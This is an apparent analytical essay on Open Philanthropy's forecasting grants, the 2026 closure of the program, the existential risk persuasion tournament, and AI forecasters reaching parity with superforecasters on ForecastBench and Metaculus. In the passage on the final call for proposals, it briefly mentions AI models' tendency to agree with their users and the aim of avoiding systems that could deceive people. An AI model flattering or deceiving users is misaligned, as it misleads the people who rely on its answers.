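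Open Philanthropy also paid for some forecasting from other budgets, which further complicates these totals. The Metaculus total includes a $532,400 grant for tournaments, which Open Philanthropy filed under risks from advanced AI; without this grant, Metaculus's share is about 25%. The FRI total leaves out two awards filed under the same heading: $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of AI experts to forecast AI's abilities, adoption and economic effects, and $100,000 for FRI to work with Steinhardt's laboratory on a test of how well language models forecast.

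Open Philanthropy paid for the Swift Centre's work on alternatives to animal products from yet another budget. Longterm Wiki's *Swift Centre — Alternative Protein Forecasting* lists it as a $116,707 contract under farm animal welfare. It was an "experimental contract", a type that Open Philanthropy vets less closely than its others. Including grants like these would raise the forecasting total only slightly.

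### The last call for proposals

In its final months the program tried to reach more organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which Tereick and Prieto wrote with help from Lukas Finnveden, invited applications until 6 February 2026. They planned to award $8–10 million, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. Even a $1 million grant would have been a tenth the size of FRI's 2025 award.

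The main subject was AI that could make forecasts more accurate or relevant. Tereick and Prieto expected AI forecasters to match or beat the best human ones soon, possibly before 2030, even without special training for the task. An AI that forecasts as well as a superforecaster would be far cheaper and could answer many questions at once. A government office could then get forecasts on its own narrow problems, rather than on questions chosen for a public website.

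They judged accuracy with scoring rules of the kind that INFER and Metaculus use, which reward forecasters for being both well calibrated and informative. A forecaster is well calibrated if things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and informative if her forecasts distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Her average Brier score is 0.21. A forecaster who correctly gives 10% on half of the days and 50% on the other half is just as well calibrated but more informative, and she gets a better score of 0.17.

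An accurate forecast can still be of no use in making a decision. If a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, few people will know what to do differently. Tereick and Prieto preferred conditional forecasts, such as how much carbon a country would emit if it adopted a particular tax, because these let a decision-maker compare options. They also wanted tools that could break a vague question about a policy's overall effect into several measurable ones, and tools that could explain the reasoning behind a forecast, since officials might not trust a machine's forecast on its track record alone.

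The other half of the call, "AI for sound reasoning", covered AI that people might use in law, universities and government even if it made no forecasts. Tereick and Prieto expected AI companies to fix obvious factual errors for commercial reasons. They worried more about faults that customers might not notice or might even like, such as a model's tendency to agree with its user. They hoped to fund tests for these faults, as well as tools that traced a claim to its original source. They were less sure about this half and expected to fund fewer projects from it.

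They had also considered whether the grants might do harm by making AI more capable in general, for instance by producing useful training data. They thought the benefits were likely to be greater, because the sums were modest and the grants focused on particular uses, but they gave no numerical estimate. They also tried to avoid encouraging systems that could act independently or deceive people.

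### The program closes

On 25 February 2026, 19 days after the application deadline, Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy was by then called, announced that it was winding down the program, now named the Forecasting Fund. It promised to finish evaluating the proposals but warned applicants that it expected to fund fewer projects than it had announced. It is unclear how many projects received money.

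The fund became inactive on 30 March, just over two years after Tereick introduced the program. At the time, he wrote about looking back in five to ten years to see whether forecasting had been a successful focus area. Coefficient Giving said it would keep making "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI, which deals with risks from advanced AI.

Coefficient Giving gave no reason for the closure in either notice and does not appear to have explained it publicly elsewhere. The continuing grants show that it had not ruled out forecasting altogether. The change may matter most to projects not closely connected to AI or another of its priorities, because they no longer have an obvious fund to apply to. Forecasting projects that concern AI will presumably have to compete with other AI work on the same terms.

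The largest known grant since then in a related field went to Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22,732,096 in general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, about half the total of all the forecasting grants on the early-2026 lists. Epoch AI also received $2,740,000 in March for a public tracker of data centres and $600,000 in July for computing.

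People use Epoch AI's data to forecast AI progress, but its work is mostly research rather than tournaments or forecasting platforms. Epoch was already a large recipient before the closure, receiving $8.5 million in April 2025, and its money did not come from the Forecasting Fund. The October grant is therefore weak evidence about what happened to the fund's budget.

### How the recipients pay their way now

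FRI has the most secure funding of the program's main recipients, because its 2025 grants cover three years. It credits Coefficient Giving and "other philanthropic foundations" for its support, and it also works for AI companies. In a reply to Abramovitch, FRI's chief executive mentioned research that Coefficient Giving had commissioned to guide its own grants. He also described partnerships on the policies that AI companies use to decide what safeguards a more capable model needs. Another commenter said that AI companies were paying FRI for forecasts of this kind. It is unclear how much of FRI's budget comes from these companies, which have a stake in some of the answers, such as how far their models raise the risk of a biological attack.

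Metaculus earns money by running tournaments and providing professional forecasters for organisations that want particular questions answered. It reported in a 2025 update that its contest that year with the investment firm Bridgewater attracted more than 17,000 competitors, over ten times the previous year's number. Its 2025 series with Astral Codex Ten had more than 3,000 forecasters. Large crowds make Metaculus more attractive to sponsors, but these figures do not show whether sponsors could pay for the whole platform without grants.

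The Swift Centre says most of its earnings have come from projects for customers that wanted forecasts to guide their decisions, including leading AI companies. In 2026 it was also advising a British minister's team. This work comes closer to the commercial demand that Tereick said his team would ask applicants about.

Other donors still fund some forecasting work. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, has made several forecasting grants. A staff member who investigated a recent one described it as a large grant to start a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. Most of the people he interviewed valued the work of producing forecasts more than the forecasts themselves, because writing the questions made colleagues define their terms and state their disagreements openly.

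The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which makes Squiggle, has stopped developing new software and no longer has full-time staff. Its founder left to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. He had struggled to raise money even for a small team, though he said he also left because of the shortage of computing power and the speed of AI progress. The institute has enough money to keep its existing tools running for at least four years.

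## What the grants produced, and whether they were worth it

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known study connected with these grants is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran from June to October 2022. Open Philanthropy had funded planning work for tournaments, but others paid to run this one. *July 2021: Long-Term Future Fund Grants* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) reported that the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller effective altruist grantmaker, covered $200,000 of the $572,000 cost and another donor paid the rest.

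About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and half were experts, including about 30 AI specialists. They forecast in four stages, first alone and then in teams. FRI rewarded accuracy and also offered prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The stages and prizes gave each group time and a financial motive to find out whether the other had better reasons for its views.

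FRI could not pay people for accuracy about the year 2100, so for dates after 2030 it used "reciprocal scoring". Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest guesses earned the most. Participants who did well tended to give lower estimates of risk. But superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

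Rose Hadshar and FRI's summary of the AI results gives these median forecasts for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts put the risk of extinction about eight times higher than the superforecasters did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's view in months of argument. They suspected that people look for evidence to confirm their views when nobody can soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

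The format may also have been at fault. In the discussion of FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants complained about hasty notes and slow replies, and one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were not a neutral sample either, since about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup.

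The disagreement also mattered less for funders than you would expect from the percentages, because both groups gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks. A funder who trusted the superforecasters completely could still have made AI their top priority.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

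| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more. Across all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than the trend rule.

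FRI hoped that the short-range questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. So far they haven't, because accuracy on them was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of existential risk. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

### The expert panel and ForecastBench

FRI now runs a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, for which Open Philanthropy paid about $1.1 million from its AI budget. It collects forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. FRI can track how their opinions change and, as questions resolve, see whose forecasts were right. FRI's chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, hopes to use the survey to identify the best forecasters of AI, which the 2022 tournament failed to do.

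The panel's subjects included AI's ability to forecast. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes FRI's summary of the February 2026 survey, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat top human forecasters on FRI's test by 2028. Superforecasters were the most optimistic group about this. Five months later, FRI announced that AI had probably matched top human forecasters.

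That test, ForecastBench, grew out of a $100,000 grant for FRI to work with Steinhardt's laboratory. It has two kinds of question. A program writes the "dataset" questions from regularly updated statistics, such as share prices and economic indicators. The "market" questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and RAND's platform, and are more often about one-off events. All the questions are about future events, so models cannot recall the answers.

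For the human forecasts, FRI recruited superforecasters and members of the public in 2024. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that each person answered 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200, and that FRI combined their answers. FRI's earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters, and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

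It happened slightly sooner. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (p = 0.41 for Cassi's and about 0.15 for the others). This does not show that they are equally accurate, because a small real difference could go undetected. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, a first for AI.

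The human scores are the weakest part of the comparison. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so FRI has to estimate how they would compare with systems answering newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but FRI acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

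Another criticism is that ForecastBench's market questions come with the current market price, so a system can do well on them by staying near a number that human traders worked out. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August reliably beat the price, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

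### Bots against professionals

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human scores by having people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Since 2024 it has compared a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best bots, which are AI systems entered by outside developers or by Metaculus itself. Its spring 2026 contest had 173 bots and 297 scored questions about events in the first five months of the year.

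A score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate. The bots scored −11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The gap nearly closed in spring 2026, when they scored −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, which is effectively a tie (p = 0.935).

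The best professionals still outperformed the best bots individually. When Wilson ranked everyone separately, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Bots were not good forecasters in general. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so the near-tie depended on choosing the best ten.

AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had won the cup for the first time. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he had already changed his mind. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) noted that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August.

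### The 2024 dispute

When Open Philanthropy announced its forecasting program in February 2024, some of the sharpest criticism came from people in the field. Eli Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, a successful forecasting team, and was affiliated with Sage, which had received money from both funders. He thought most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants had much lower expected value than its AI safety grants. He called Metaculus and INFER "underwhelming on publicly observable impact per dollar" and doubted that their private influence was enough to compensate. He wrote that the 2020 AI tournament had attracted few forecasters and had probably improved almost no important decisions.

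Lifland also thought that effective altruists overrated superforecasters. He guessed that 30–60% of full-time AI safety workers could qualify as superforecasters if they put in the time, and he expected specialists to do better than superforecasters in many technical fields. The tournament results published later partly support him, because the experts were less wrong about AI than the superforecasters were, though both groups were too cautious.

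He later said that he had overstated a few points and been too harsh about projects unrelated to AI. He was not confident that the program shouldn't exist, and he wanted funding for AI forecasting tools and for forecasts of specific AI dangers. The program did move toward AI forecasting tools with its grants to Mantic and FutureSearch and its final call for proposals.

Ozzie Gooen, who founded the institute that makes Squiggle, compared forecasting to accounting, which rarely leads to one big decision but keeps an organisation on course. Even he thought that more than 95% of Manifold and much of Metaculus were not useful.

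Tereick offered the persuasion tournament as an example of success. He said it had certainly affected the beliefs of some effective altruists, and through them how money was allocated and which careers people chose. But another commenter had already pointed out that the movement did not seem to have changed how it spent its money, even though superforecasters were far less worried about existential risk than most effective altruists. Some individuals may well have changed careers, but no one has published a count.

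Tereick argued more generally that accurate information leads to better decisions, and that forecasting from statistical models is already a large industry in finance, marketing and sport. Judgmental forecasting might be harder to develop, and companies might each be waiting for someone else to pay for the research. This is a reasonable explanation for the lack of commercial demand, but demand would also be lacking if the method weren't worth buying.

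### The 2026 dispute

Abramovitch made a broader attack two years later in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He wrote that effective altruists had spent "near $100M" on forecasting and could not point to decisions that were demonstrably better as a result. He contrasted this with causes that had gotten hens out of cages or saved lives from malaria. He accepted that funders should sometimes make risky bets, but thought they should stop when the bets fail. He thought forecasting kept its funding because it was an enjoyable game that had become part of the movement's culture.

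Rosenberg replied that much of FRI's influence on AI companies and senior US national security officials was confidential. FRI had shown details to its funders but could not publish them. Abramovitch answered that people whose jobs depend on forecasting are likely to overestimate its usefulness. Confidentiality is plausible in this kind of work, but outsiders cannot tell whether the advice changed a decision or improved it.

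Rosenberg did give one example that others could partly check. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but didn't think that progress would settle their disagreements about AI's effects. He said this partly inspired Open Philanthropy's request for proposals for better benchmarks, which cites the tournament. The forecasts underestimated how fast AI would improve, but they correctly suggested that better benchmarks would be needed. We can't tell from the citation whether Open Philanthropy would have made the request anyway, and Steinhardt's contest had already given it good reason to expect benchmarks to become too easy.

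He also listed citations of FRI's research in the International AI Safety Report and major newspapers. Citations are easy to verify, but they measure attention rather than influence on decisions. Rosenberg acknowledged that he had been disappointed by the accuracy of both experts' and superforecasters' predictions of AI progress, and that he was uncertain whether forecasting research would have enough impact in future.

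Other defenders pointed to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, and to Ajeya Cotra's research on when transformative AI might arrive. Both influenced the debate about AI, but they were long arguments by small teams and provide little evidence about the value of the platforms and tournaments that received most of the grants.

The Swift Centre agreed with much of Abramovitch's criticism but drew a different conclusion. Its representative thought most of the money should not have gone to platforms and research, and that a few hundred thousand dollars would be enough to maintain a core platform such as Metaculus. The representative said that helping institutions use forecasts in their decisions, which is the Swift Centre's own business, "was just never funded".

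The Swift Centre's "never" is too strong, because ARLIS received $8 million for platforms on which government policymakers would choose the questions. But that grant may support the Swift Centre's underlying point, since asking officials for questions did not guarantee that anyone would act on the answers. In 2024, one commenter asked who read INFER's reports and whether its staff were in regular contact with senior officials.

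### Forecasts in research

Eva Vivalt, an economist who works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, gave the most concrete example of a use for forecasting outside AI. Researchers have to decide how many people to recruit for an experiment, which depends on how large an effect they expect. If the true effect is half as large as they assumed, they need about four times as many participants to detect it equally well. A poor guess can make a study too small to detect the effect, or larger than necessary, which wastes money.

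Vivalt said she would no longer run an experiment without using forecasts in this calculation. Abramovitch suggested just asking three smart people. She replied that this is also forecasting, and that we know it works because of research. Five forecasts already capture much of the benefit of a crowd. In her own work, combining forecasts cut the average squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments cut the remainder by about 60%, leaving roughly a sixth of the original error.

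This is good evidence against the claim that forecasting is useless. It is weaker evidence about the grants in dispute, because her platform had received very little effective altruist money. Its forecasters also tend to know the subject and the research methods, unlike many people who answer technical questions on a public site.

### Checking the cost and choosing a comparison

The documented grants come to much less than $100 million. Open Philanthropy lists about $45 million, and perhaps $5 million more is missing from its lists. Two FRI awards from Open Philanthropy's AI budget add $1.2 million, the FTX Future Fund announced about $5.2 million, and the persuasion tournament cost $572,000. The total is roughly $57 million, even if FTX paid every award in full.

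Smaller funders and undisclosed grants would raise the figure, but they would have to add another $43 million to reach Abramovitch's estimate, which he said came from adding up totals in Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets. A wider definition of forecasting could explain some of the gap. One commenter thought that spending on AI forecasting might reach $10 million a year, but only if it included projects such as *AI 2027* and METR, an organisation that tests AI models. If forecasting failed, the lower total means that less money was lost, but it isn't evidence that forecasting succeeded.

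Abramovitch compared forecasting with malaria nets and cage-free campaigns, which any research would struggle to match. The comparison also mixes the question of which causes to fund with the question of how to spend money within a cause. Most of the forecasting money came from budgets for reducing global catastrophic risks and would probably not have gone to malaria or hens. Rosenberg preferred to compare FRI with think tanks and with research organisations such as Our World in Data and Epoch AI. In the same discussion he accepted that FRI's work, most of which concerns AI, should also be judged against other AI grants. That comparison, which is close to the one Lifland had used, is the most relevant for a funder deciding where to spend its next million dollars.

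Forecasting grants made up about 1.1% of Open Philanthropy's spending, so they would have been worthwhile if they had made the rest about 1.1% more effective. But there is no public estimate of their effect on Open Philanthropy's other grants. Vivalt is planning a randomised trial that would test the disputed effect of forecasts on decisions far more directly than citations or testimonials can.

### What AI forecasters mean for the funding

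The results of 2026 support Tereick and Prieto's expectation that AI would soon match the best human forecasters. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander, the author of Astral Codex Ten, estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. He expected the general models to match top human forecasters by the end of the year.

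If he is right, the grants contributed little to the progress. Companies built those general models for other reasons, and the specialised systems mostly add research steps and instructions to them. Open Philanthropy's known grants to Mantic and FutureSearch came to less than $1 million. They may have helped two capable companies (Mantic's bot was fifth in the Metaculus Cup in late August), but AI would very probably have become good at forecasting without the grants.

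The grants contributed more to measuring the progress. Three of the four platforms that supply ForecastBench's market questions had received money from one of the two funders, and Metaculus provided the professional forecasters for the most direct contests. Without this work, people would have had to rely more on companies' own claims about their systems.

The same progress makes human forecasts harder to sell. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance. A team of human superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost thousands of dollars. Preseen's system gave 8.8% and a single human superforecaster gave 5–10%, though this agreement does not show that the forecasts were right.

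Public platforms may still be useful to AI systems. If these systems rely on market prices, their predictions could get worse when fewer people trade or forecast, and Dominus's analysis gives some reason to worry about this. Someone also has to write clear questions and decide how they resolve. These are reasons to keep a few good platforms going, perhaps at the modest cost the Swift Centre suggested, but weaker reasons to spend millions more on making human crowds more accurate.

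Cheaper forecasts may not persuade officials who ignored free ones, but they could remove some practical obstacles. Rosenberg expects policy researchers to be able to ask about their exact problem, supply confidential documents and get a detailed explanation. He has found that decision-makers most often want conditional forecasts, which Alexander put first on his list of abilities that AI forecasters have yet to demonstrate.
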